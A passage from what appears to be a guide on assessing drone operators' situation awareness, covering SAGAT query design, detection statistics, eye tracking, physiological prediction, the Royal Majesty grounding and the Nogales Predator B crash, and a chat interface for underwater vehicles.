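The more queries the testers report, though, the more likely they are to report a difference that isn't real. With 12 independent queries and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of finding at least one false difference between two identical interfaces is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The testers should decide before the trial which few queries they will use to judge the interface, and retest any surprising results from the others before relying on them.

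### Testing the questions first

SAGAT is a procedure rather than a ready-made questionnaire, so each new job needs its own scenarios and queries. In *Implementation of a situation awareness assessment tool for evaluation of human-robot interfaces* (2005), Scholtz and colleagues wrote scenarios and queries for supervisors of autonomous road vehicles. They wanted to compare how well different interface designs helped supervisors build situation awareness.

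The researchers ran three experiments. The first two tested and refined the method. In the third, they applied the refined version to their own graphical interface to examine the method's sensitivity, meaning how readily its scores reflect a difference in awareness.

The order matters because a bad set of queries can make any two interfaces look equal. If everyone can answer "How many drones are flying?" with either interface, the query can't distinguish them, and neither can a query that nobody can answer. A team that went straight to the comparison might conclude that its new display made no difference, when the queries were too easy or too hard to show one. Scholtz and colleagues address this possibility in their third experiment, before anyone relies on the scores.

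The survey team could run a similar check by building a deliberately worse interface. If they remove the sign that B's timer has expired, scores on the query about B's return should fall, while scores on queries about A should stay much the same. If scores on the B query don't fall, the query is too easy, too hard or about something that operators learn elsewhere on the screen. Passing this check would show that the method can detect a large fault, though perhaps not the smaller differences between two competent designs.

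### Augmented reality against a phone

One experiment found a benefit that a total score would have made harder to see. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared augmented-reality (AR) glasses, which draw graphics over the real world, with a map on a phone for people working alongside a robot dog.

The 30 participants, 15 with each interface, worked in a cluttered room of about nine metres by seven, laid out to resemble a search-and-rescue site. The robot went ahead to find which of ten tables needed attention, and the participants followed and solved a word search at each. A researcher steered the robot along a fixed route so everyone faced the same situation. Both interfaces showed the robot's position, its planned path and the way to the next table. The glasses overlaid these on the wearer's view of the room and added a small map in the corner.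 The phone users wore the same glasses, which tracked their position and eyes and displayed the test questions.

The testers stopped each participant three times. Each time, the headset went white, the robot paused, and the participant answered three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, one for each level of situation awareness. At the first stop, a remote-control car had just driven out from behind a table. The participant had to give its direction, decide whether it was moving towards his or her path, and predict whether it would cross ahead or behind. The equivalent questions about the robot were where it was, whether it was getting closer and whether it could collide with someone standing still.

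The AR glasses helped people perceive the robot but didn't reliably improve anything else. At the first stop, 13 of 15 AR users knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of 15 phone users. If the question had four options, correcting for guessing would lower these scores from 87% and 47% to 82% and 29%. In the statistical model of the robot questions, AR users had about four times the odds of answering a perception question correctly, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.065). The advantage was significantly smaller for prediction questions, on which AR users did slightly worse, if anything. None of the nine questions about the surroundings showed a significant difference.

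The finding about the robot's position is fragile. Qu and colleagues examined the three perception questions about the robot separately after fitting their main model, and only this result was significant. If one more AR user had answered wrongly, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the perception question at the second stop was rather easy and that the robot was close enough to hear at the third, so the three questions weren't equally good tests of the interface.

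Their eye-tracking data may explain why awareness of the surroundings didn't improve. Phone users spent 65% of their fixation time (the time their gaze rested on something) looking at the phone, whereas AR users spent 35% on the small map. But AR users spent another 28% on the graphics drawn over the room, so they looked at the physical surroundings for about 30% of the time, almost the same as the phone group.

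A usability test would not have shown any of this, because the two interfaces received similar usability ratings, 84 out of 100 for the glasses and 79 for the phone. Reported workload and walking time did not differ significantly either.

The result is a reason to ask the survey operator about the airspace as well as the drones, although it doesn't apply directly to someone who watches four drones from elsewhere and can't hear them. A vivid line showing C's new route might help the operator find C but draw attention away from a storm moving towards A.

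### Do the scores predict performance?

One reason to measure awareness is that better awareness should lead to better performance. The two main attempts to combine the evidence have produced different estimates of how strong this link is.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM and with real-time probes, which are questions asked during the task. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM. The average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM.

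These figures depend heavily on how Endsley chose which results to count. A measure got full marks for predicting performance in a paper if at least one of the paper's correlations was positive and significant, however many were not. The averages included only correlations that were significant or nearly so. Endsley reasoned that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, so a method shouldn't be marked down when the awareness and performance being compared are unrelated.

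Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that Endsley's filtering judged whether correlations were relevant by their results. They returned to 38 of Endsley's 46 papers on performance and found 241 reported correlations, of which only 117 were positive and significant. They calculated an average correlation of 0.29 across all 241, compared with 0.46 for Endsley's filtered results. Awareness scores would account for about 21% of the variation in performance at a correlation of 0.46, and about 8% at 0.29.

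The filter has this effect because the studies are small. Half had 24 participants or fewer. With 24, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to pass even the looser threshold of "nearly significant", so the average of those that passed could hardly have been low. Full marks were also easy to get, because a paper needed only one significant result. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 participants has a 41% chance of being significant. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or 79%. Bakdash and colleagues add that Endsley's sensitivity scores used the same rule, which makes the 94% weaker evidence than it appears.

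Their own average could still be too high. In 14 of the papers, they counted 139 results that the researchers had evidently tested but hadn't reported in detail, usually because they weren't significant. Ten papers had also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One of these reported a correlation from 10 participants as though there were 54. The same mistake is possible in a SAGAT trial, where five freezes with 10 operators produce 50 sets of answers from only 10 people.

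*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash and colleagues, 2021), a wider search by much of the same team, reached a similar figure. It collected 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. The paper concludes that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, also found a positive link and described it as moderate.

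The unfiltered figures give a more believable estimate of the average correlation, but Endsley is right that relevance matters. Knowing D's charge should help an operator call D back in time, and there is no reason to expect it to improve A's photographs. Averaging the two correlations will give a low figure even if the first is strong. Testers can account for relevance without the filter by writing down, before the trial, which query should correlate with which outcome, then reporting all of those correlations, significant or not.

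An interface can still help when the correlation is low, because these correlations generally compare people within a study. If a new display makes every operator aware of D's shortage, awareness no longer varies, so it can't correlate with anything, even though the display has saved the drone. To find out whether a display improves performance, testers have to compare performance with and without it. They can't infer the improvement from a higher awareness score.

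### Objections to the concept

Some critics see a problem with the concept of situation awareness itself, beyond the statistical ones. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that it can become a circular explanation. An operator is said to have lost drone D because he or she lost situation awareness, and the evidence for that is that the operator lost drone D. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, similarly argued that terms of this kind replace one label with another without describing any mental process, and can't be proved wrong by any observation.

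Endsley answered the critics in 2015, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* and other papers. She argued that situation awareness has a definition and its own measures, separate from performance, and that it makes good performance more likely without guaranteeing it. She also argued that investigators who identify a lapse in awareness should go on to look for its causes.

This answers Flach's objection as long as the testers take the separate measurement. In a SAGAT trial, they score the operator's knowledge of D before anyone knows whether D will get home, so loss of situation awareness could turn out to be the wrong explanation. After an accident without such a record, "loss of situation awareness" often only describes the bad outcome. In the Austin school bus case, for instance, the phrase would only restate that the agent gave the wrong answer.

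Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint is harder to dismiss. A theory that predicts only that awareness will probably help in some task, by some measure, is compatible with almost any result. Bakdash and colleagues argue that the theory becomes unfalsifiable in practice if researchers count only the correlations that support it. If researchers name the expected correlations in advance, they can at least refute a specific claim, such as that operators who know about D's battery call D back sooner.

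A different objection draws on the view of Neville Stanton and colleagues that awareness is a property of the whole system of people and equipment. In their view, nobody needs to know everything, provided each person or device has the right information when it is needed. A pilot who doesn't remember the correct landing speed can read it from a card. SAGAT blanks the screen and questions one person, which removes part of the system it is supposed to assess.

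Endsley replied that a device can hold data but doesn't understand them, and that somebody still has to interpret what it shows. The theory already covers teams, in which each member needs the awareness their own job requires. Moens and colleagues leave the dispute open and treat situation awareness as a concept whose meaning depends on context and on whether the researcher is studying a person, a group or a system.

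For the survey, the two views lead to much the same test as long as one person is in charge. D's software may hold every number needed to work out that D can't get home, but if only the operator can call it back, the operator has to find out in time. The tests differ more when several people share the work. If a technician watches the batteries while the operator watches the routes, the operator would lose marks for failing a SAGAT query about D's charge, even though tracking it is the technician's job. It would be fairer to ask the technician about the charge and the operator whether D can get home, and to record how long the warning takes to pass from one to the other.

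## Perception: whether the operator notices states and events

Perception succeeds when the operator notices the right state or event, on the right vehicle, in time to act. If an operator sees drone D's low-battery warning but attributes it to drone A, they have missed D's problem and raised a false alarm about A. An operator who reads D's charge correctly but too late to act has also missed the problem.

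An operator may miss an event because the display is at fault. In *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*, Donmez, Brzezinski and colleagues (2008) count missing information and poorly marked changes as display faults.

### How events escape notice

Sometimes the information is out of date or never arrives. If a drone's symbol looks the same whether its last report is one second old or 20, the operator can't tell how far the drone may have flown since. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) recommends a halo or colour that fades as the data age. The paper covers interfaces for detecting intruding drones, but operators of those interfaces also follow many moving symbols on a map. An operator who is looking elsewhere is unlikely to notice a slow fade, so an important loss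 of data needs an alert as well.

Operators can miss information that has reached the interface if the display is cluttered. Doroftei and colleagues suggest keeping the map and alerts permanently in view and letting operators open other details when they need them. For the survey, motor temperatures could stay hidden until one left its normal range.

Operators may miss an alert because it is too faint, or because there are so many alerts that they stop paying attention. Doroftei and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by the severity of the problem and the system's confidence in detecting it, grouping alerts that arrive together, and limiting repeats about the same drone. A two-second dropout in B's link might then produce a small mark on the map, while the expiry of B's timer would sound a tone. These recommendations come from observing several manufacturers' systems in use, so a team would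 still need to test them on its own interface.

Changes are especially easy to miss when they happen while attention is elsewhere. A sudden change normally attracts the eye, but even a brief interruption can mask it, an effect called change blindness. Suppose D's battery symbol turns from green to amber while the operator is reading C's new route. When the operator looks back, the symbol is already amber, so there is no visible change to attract the eye. In the counter-drone systems, a small timeline for each drone, marking when the sensors had found and lost it, helped operators catch up after an interruption. A replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds also helped.

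### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The ship had a full crew, but its officers, much like the survey operator, were supervising while an autopilot steered along a programmed route.

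NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship off its route by an average of about half a mile an hour.

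The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in very small characters on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one. The autopilot didn't check the part of the receiver's data that marked the position as invalid, so the console kept showing the ship on its planned route.

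Another alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had changed mode, both calculations used the same heading and speed, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and regular comparison with it should have exposed the error.

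The officers didn't notice the error for more than 34 hours. They testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant but hadn't seen them during the voyage, although they had presumably looked at the screen dozens of times to read the coordinates. They therefore understood the mode indicators but failed to notice them.

Besides the display, the NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, their training, and the second officer's failure to act on several warnings. That officer told the captain he had seen a buoy when he hadn't, and took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The depth alarm was also set to zero instead of the usual three metres. With the usual setting, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

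The NTSB recommended critical alarms that continue until somebody silences them. If every small fault on four drones set off such an alarm, the alarms would soon become clutter, so it makes sense to reserve them for changes such as B's return home. Testers can check whether an operator notices a change of mode by triggering one while the operator is doing their usual work in their usual place. On the Royal Majesty, testers could have unplugged the antenna in port and seen whether the officer at the console noticed.

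### Adding more vehicles

Each additional vehicle leaves less time to watch the others. Suppose an operator with no alerts looks at each of four drones in turn for 10 seconds. Drone C then goes unwatched for 30 seconds in every 40. If it leaves its route during the first 10 of those 30 seconds, the operator won't see the change within the 20-second deadline. If the change comes at a random moment, the chance of this is 25%. With eight drones, C goes unwatched for 70 seconds in every 80, and the chance of missing the deadline rises to 63%.

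*FleetScape* (2026), which describes an interface for drone fleets, notes that many existing interfaces split information among camera feeds, panels of readings and flat maps, so operators struggle to form a coherent picture. It also mentions "fan-out", an estimate of how many drones one person can control. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone can work without help divided by the time the operator spends on each intervention. A drone that works for two minutes after 20 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of six. But an operator who has time to command six drones may still miss a lost link on one of them.

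A single overview is one way to reduce the splitting. In an experiment at the US Naval Postgraduate School, participants supervised four simulated aircraft and sent them to investigate stationary ground targets. In *Single operator control of multiple uninhabited air vehicles situational awareness requirement*, Sebalj (2008) compared their decisions with and without an extra display that showed the aircraft's positions on the ground map and relative to one another. With the overview, participants more accurately chose the aircraft nearest to a target that needed another look. They didn't decide faster, although Sebalj had expected them to.

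Greater accuracy without a loss of speed is a good reason to provide an overview to operators who have to choose between aircraft. However, the participants were looking for a position that was always available, and they looked when the task required them to. The survey operator also has to notice, without being prompted to look, that B has lost its link. An extra display could make that harder by adding another place to look.

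*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) examines how well pilots keep track of where their drones are as the number of drones grows. Five professional military helicopter pilots in a simulator assigned tasks to drones on a touch-screen map, starting with one drone and gradually working up to seven. From time to time, a text instruction told them to look at a particular drone. The researchers measured how long the pilot's gaze took to reach the drone after leaving the text, reasoning that a pilot who knew where it was would look straight at it.

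| Drones | Measurements | Median time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Shillig and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that pilots lose track of drones once they have more than two. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the median response time for four drones was almost as short as for two. The pilots always worked with the larger numbers of drones later, so practice or tiredness could have affected their response times. Some very slow responses with two drones probably came from too little training. The paper also reports 59 measurements, although five pilots with eight instructions each should produce 40.

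The recordings of individual glances are more useful. Pilots who knew a drone's location looked towards it almost at once. Others looked first at the wrong drone, often one they had just dealt with, and then corrected themselves. This suggests using the survey to check whether operators confuse drone B with the one they last commanded.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Testers count a hit when the operator reports an event and a miss when the operator doesn't. They count a false alarm when the operator reports a harmless change, listed before the trial, as an event. Testers have to count false alarms as well as misses because an operator who reports every flicker on the screen will miss very little.

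Signal detection theory combines these counts. It assumes that every change makes some impression on the operator, that real events make a stronger impression on average, and that the operator reports anything above a personal threshold. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions made by events and by harmless changes, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow normal distributions with the same spread,

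d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here *H* is the proportion of events operators report, and *F* is the proportion of harmless changes they report as events. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means operators can't tell events from harmless changes.

Suppose interface 1 gives 80% hits and 10% false alarms, while interface 2 gives 90% hits and 30% false alarms:

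Interface 1: d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

Interface 2: d′ = 1.28 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.81

Operators catch more events with interface 2 because they report more readily, but they are worse at telling events from harmless changes than with interface 1. If operators using interface 1 lowered their threshold for reporting until their false alarm rate was also 30%, they would catch almost 95% of events, according to the theory.

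Interface 1's higher d′ doesn't necessarily make it the better choice as operators currently use it. In a long flight with 10 events and 200 harmless changes, its operators would catch eight events and raise 20 false alarms, while operators of interface 2 would catch nine and raise 60. Catching the extra event therefore requires 40 more needless checks, which take 10 minutes at 15 seconds each. That may be worthwhile if the event is the loss of a drone, but not if the checks cause the operator to miss something else. The team could also try keeping interface 1 and training its operators to report more readily, so that they catch more events while retaining the higher d′.

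The index needs plenty of data. With only 10 events and 20 harmless changes for each interface, the standard error of the difference between these two values would be about 0.85, far more than the difference. A perfect score is also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of events, so that 10 hits out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, and to adjust the false alarms in the same way.

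### Time to notice

An operator may notice every event but notice some too late. Response time should be measured from when the event happens, not from when the display shows it. If the screen takes six seconds to show that B's link is down and the operator notices five seconds later, the response takes 11 seconds and misses the 10-second deadline. Recording both delays shows that speeding up the display would help more than speeding up the operator.

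When testers time how long an operator takes to notice an event, they may struggle to decide when to stop timing. Doroftei and colleagues propose measuring the time until the operator acknowledges an alert. This is easy to record, but an operator can dismiss an alert without reading it, or notice it at once and finish another job before acknowledging it. Testers can ask operators to say aloud what they have noticed and on which drone, although this adds to the operators' work. Testers can also use freeze queries, which pause the trial to ask what operators know at that moment, without requiring them to report every event.

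Events that operators never notice have no detection time, and leaving them out of the average can make detection look fast on a poor interface. Suppose 10 operators use one interface and seven notice D's low charge, after 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. The other three haven't noticed it when the trial ends at 180 seconds. With a second interface, only four of 10 operators notice, after 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds. The average time among those who noticed is 54 seconds with the first interface and 35 with the second, although twice as many operators missed the low charge with the second.

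Entering 180 seconds for each miss is better but still too low, because those operators might have needed another ten minutes. Statisticians call such a time "censored", meaning they know only that it is longer than the observation period. The simplest accurate summary is the proportion of operators who noticed by the deadline, 70% with the first interface and 40% with the second. The median also works when more than half of the operators noticed. It is 70 seconds for the first interface, but for the second the testers know only that it exceeds 180 seconds.

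When observation ends at different times for different operators, testers can estimate the proportion still unaware with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. Suppose one of 10 operators notices after 20 seconds, leaving 90% unaware. At 25 seconds, a computer fault ends another operator's trial. Eight operators remain, and one of them notices at 30 seconds, so the estimated proportion still unaware falls to 90% × 7/8, or about 79%. The interrupted trial counts for as long as it lasted. This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to awareness. If a trial ends because nobody noticed D's battery running low and D came down in a field, the testers should record a miss.

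### Looking without noticing

An eye tracker records where people look, when and for how long, without questioning them. It is good at ruling out explanations. For example, if D's charge appears in only one place and the operator never looked there, the operator didn't read it. The tracker has to be accurate enough to show which of several neighbouring symbols the operator is looking at. An error of 0.3 degrees, typical of a good desk-mounted tracker, is about three millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away.

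A glance at the right place doesn't prove that the operator noticed anything. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), a study of displays for drivers, notes that people absorbed in one task often miss an unexpected event even while looking at it. In one experiment, many viewers of a video of people passing basketballs failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit walk through the group. *Jurassic Mark* (2021) cites a later eye-tracking study in which those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it.

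Expectation is a large part of the explanation, since people searching for something know that it may appear. Trial participants who have just heard that a drone may lose its link will watch for it, whereas a working operator may not have seen a link fail for months. A trial should therefore include some events that nobody has mentioned to the participants.

The features that attract the eye can also differ from those that help people recognise a problem. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, showed 59 people photographs, some edited with an AI tool, and asked whether each had been altered. Participants spent about 60% of their viewing time on large edits and 16% on small ones. Whether an edit made sense in the scene had no significant effect on how much attention it drew, but strongly affected whether people recognised it as fake. Participants looked at the edited area in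 81% of the analysed trials, but judged only about half of the edited pictures correctly.

Deng's study used still photographs and tracked participants' eyes with ordinary webcams, which are imprecise. Even so, the result suggests a weakness in the gap-filling map. Making B's symbol larger would attract more glances, but a symbol moving smoothly along the survey line would still look normal, so the map has to make B look different once its position is only a guess.

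*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) used eye tracking to help operators during the task. The 25 participants, mostly students in military training, commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for threats to a convoy. The researchers called them away twice in each trial to do something else. In one of each participant's two trials, a message, colour change or flashing box appeared if the participant hadn't looked at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds of a critical change. Participants performed significantly better with these cues, although 88% did not notice them.

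The software treated a look as proof of noticing, so it gave no cue to anyone who looked at a change without taking it in. It probably would not have helped the officers on the Royal Majesty when they read coordinates beside the letters "DR". Jei and colleagues also found that participants who looked longer and more often at critical areas tended to perform worse. A long look can mean somebody is struggling to find or understand something, so testers shouldn't use viewing time as an awareness score.

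Gaze data and operators' reports are most useful together. If operators never look at D's battery indicator, the team should move it or add an alert. If they look at it but don't report the low charge, a clearer symbol is more likely to help.

### Predicting awareness from physiological signals

Brain activity, heart rate, breathing and sweating also change as people work, and a computer might be able to estimate awareness from them. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested this with 31 participants, who wore six kinds of sensor while doing four flight tasks at once in a simulator. The 24-minute simulation stopped 12 times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness.

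The researchers then adjusted the scores for question difficulty, averaged them over three consecutive stops, and built statistical models to predict the results. They measured the models' accuracy with Q², which is 1 if predictions on held-out data are perfect and 0 if they are no more accurate than always guessing the average score.

| Score | One model using all sensors | Separate models for each sensor, combined | Eye tracking and brain activity (EEG) only |
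|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Prediction | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals contain some information about awareness. When the researchers shuffled the scores and rebuilt the models 50 times, none of the shuffled versions did as well as the real ones. But the models left at least 79% of the variation in perception unexplained. Smith and colleagues accept that the predictions may not yet be good enough to use during real operations.

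The study also doesn't establish how well the method works for new people. The researchers held back a fifth of the data at a time, but every participant appeared in every fifth. The models could learn, for example, that a person with a certain pupil size usually scored well, and use that to predict the person's other scores. The researchers chose their models partly by leaving out one participant at a time, but the published results don't come from that test. Averaging over three stops may also have made the predictions look better, because neighbouring scores share two of their three stops, and one could be in the training data while the other was in the test data.

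To test properly whether the model works for new operators, testers would build the whole model from 30 people's data, predict the 31st person's scores, and repeat this until each person had been left out once. Even a model that passed would estimate only a general level of awareness. To find out whether an operator has noticed that B's link is down, testers would still have to ask the operator or watch what the operator does.

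## Comprehension: whether the operator knows what it means

An operator can see drone C's new route clearly without understanding it. Understanding it means knowing what C is doing, what mode it is in, why it changed route, and how the change affects the mission. Here, C is in its replanning mode, so it may turn again without the operator's approval. It turned because the airspace ahead has closed. The new route goes around the closed area, so C will miss the part of the survey that lies inside.

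An operator might understand only part of this. One who hasn't connected the turn with the closure might think C has gone off course and order it back into closed airspace. Another might understand why C detoured but still wrongly tell the client that the survey is complete.

Modes cause trouble because the same action can have different effects in different modes. *FleetScape* uses the term "mode error" for cases in which a system doesn't behave as its operator expects, and Donmez and colleagues include mode confusion in their list of display faults. An operator can read the word "AUTO" beside C without knowing what the mode does, so it is better to ask them what would happen if they pushed the control stick to the left. Depending on its mode, C might ignore the stick, shift its route slightly or abandon the route.

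### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a control station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on what the console was controlling.

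| Lever position | Console controlling the camera | Console flying the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the camera's iris | Keeps the fuel valve open |
| Middle | Locks the iris | Shuts off the fuel and stops the engine |
| Back | Closes the iris | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind |

The lever on the agent's console was usually in the middle. Before transferring control to that console, the pilot had to set its levers to match those on the console they were leaving.

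Shortly after 3 a.m., a screen on the pilot's console went blank and came back with frozen data. The pilot told the agent they needed to switch places, and the agent left the station. The pilot was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist, so the lever stayed in the middle.

At 3:32:57 the pilot transferred control, which shut off the fuel. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared. The pilot noticed that the aircraft wasn't holding its altitude but didn't know why. According to a technician in the station, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. The two of them then shut down the ground end of the radio link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb and fly a programmed route. With its engine stopped, the aircraft couldn't climb. It sank below the reach of the ground antenna, the crew failed to restore the link, and the aircraft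 hit the ground at about 3:50.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency that owned the drone, explains that the pilot could see the drone losing altitude, but the cause was much harder to find. The upper display on the first console normally showed engine data, which turned red when something was wrong. The second console usually omitted this data because the camera operator didn't need it. The engine-out warning appeared on a lower display, among other highlighted warnings in no order of importance. An alarm also sounded, but it used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite connection.

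The second console had not locked up. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if they had diagnosed the failure quickly. A Coast Guard crew had managed this in 2004, after a similar switch cut off the fuel to a very similar aircraft.

The pilot's explanation was wrong but plausible, because the first console had just frozen and the station's log listed 16 lockups since December. The display was not the only problem. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a required instructor as the probable cause. The pilot also had only 27 hours on the Predator B, compared with 519 on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match. Still, testing only whether the pilot had noticed something wrong would have missed the display's main fault.

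### Questions that a label can't answer

If the screen shows "C: REPLANNING, AIRSPACE", "What is C doing?" would be a poor comprehension query, because an operator could repeat the label without knowing what it means for the survey.

A good query would be "Which of C's survey lines, if any, will it miss if nobody changes its current plan?" The operator can't read the answer off a label and has to compare C's new route with the lines it was supposed to fly. Testers can check the answer against C's planning log. They should ask the same question about the other drones too, so that they don't give a hint by singling out C.

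The trial of *FleetScape* shows how easily a comprehension query can turn into a perception query. Six pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. During each freeze, they had to say how many drones were no longer working automatically, which counted as perception, and the cause for each, which counted as comprehension. The possible causes were GPS loss, a near collision, a return to base and manual control.

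| Drones | Perception: how many have stopped | Comprehension: what stopped each one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The two sets of scores are almost the same. One likely reason is that the interface's status board listed each drone's state and alerts in words, so a pilot who remembered the board could answer both questions. The fall in scores after five drones is also hard to interpret, because larger fleets had more GPS failures, so pilots had more causes to remember. A question about what the GPS failures meant for the inspection would have tested comprehension better.

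### Diagnosing the cause

The query about missed lines tests whether an operator knows what C's turn implies, but an operator could answer it without knowing why C turned. To test whether operators know the reason, testers can offer them several explanations that would all produce the same turn, such as closed airspace, another aircraft, strong wind or a faulty position reading. Testers then need several trials in which C makes the same turn for different reasons, so that operators can't rely on guessing the usual answer.

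Testers can also ask operators which observation would show which explanation is right. At Nogales, a frozen console and a stopped engine could both explain a display that had stopped making sense, and the torque and exhaust temperature on the lower display could have shown which had happened. An operator who can name such a check can find out if their first explanation is wrong.

In practice, faults often occur together. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) describes sea trials in which an instrument's software restarts, the acoustic link weakens and a navigation sensor intermittently loses contact with the seabed. Each fault may be manageable, but the operator has to work out which came first and which others it caused. Similarly, if drone C's video starts to stutter just after it turns, an operator might suspect a failing camera when the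 new route has in fact put a hill between the drone and the antenna.

Celi and colleagues suggest time-to-diagnosis as a measure. Testers would introduce a fault with a known cause and time how long the operator takes to name it. The timing should continue until the operator gives the correct diagnosis. The Nogales pilot settled on an explanation within about two minutes, which would count as a fast diagnosis if testers didn't check whether it was correct.

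### Briefing a successor

Testers can use a shift change to find out what operators understand. The outgoing operator briefs a successor, who then answers queries before seeing the displays. Testers also query the outgoing operator. If neither knows that C will miss part of the survey, the interface or the first operator's training may be at fault. If only the outgoing operator knows, the briefing did not convey it. The successor should then take over and answer again, because a good display may fill the gaps in a poor briefing.

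The accident pilot at Nogales described the 3 a.m. briefing as normal, but another pilot had set the aircraft's initial lost-link altitude to 9,000 feet, although the aircraft was operating at around 15,000. The NTSB found that the pilots didn't know what path the aircraft would take at the start of its lost-link procedure. Asking the incoming pilot "Where will it go if the link fails now?" might have exposed that gap in their knowledge before anybody cut the link.

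*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that remote ship operators qualify by demonstrating anomaly diagnosis and emergency handovers in simulators, with degraded sensors and delayed communications, rather than by completing a course. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) includes a small study of a different kind of handover, from automation to a person. Five participants imagined they were responsible for ten ferries, and took control of a real vessel during a sea trial. Interviews about their awareness, workload and trust are useful for finding design problems, but don't establish how accurately they understood the vessel.

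### MIRIAM

Letting operators ask questions about a vehicle can also help them understand it. MIRIAM, a chat interface for autonomous underwater vehicles, runs beside a conventional map and status table. It uses fixed rules and templates to answer questions about a vehicle's progress, battery, faults and plans, and it also sends alerts.

*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) tested MIRIAM with 16 employees of the company that made the original map interface, all of whom had worked on it. Each participant watched a recorded simulation of one vehicle's mission at eight times normal speed, with the chat working alongside it. The researchers paused the mission at set points and asked eight questions in all about perception, comprehension and prediction. After each answer, participants said whether it came from the chat, the map interface or both.

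On average, participants answered 85.2% of the questions correctly, or nearly seven out of eight. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 answers and the map interface for 3.9, and answers that used both count towards both figures. Participants who used the chat more tended to score higher (correlation 0.72, controlling for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams).

Robb and colleagues take this as evidence that adding chat improves awareness, but the study had no group using the map interface alone, so the 85.2% might have been just as high without MIRIAM. The correlation doesn't show that chat improved awareness either, because the chat may have been a quicker way to look up these particular answers. If MIRIAM reports that a survey is 20% complete, a participant can repeat the figure without knowing whether the mission is in trouble. One participant complained that MIRIAM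 could report a "general electric fault" but couldn't explain what that was. The team added explanations to later versions.

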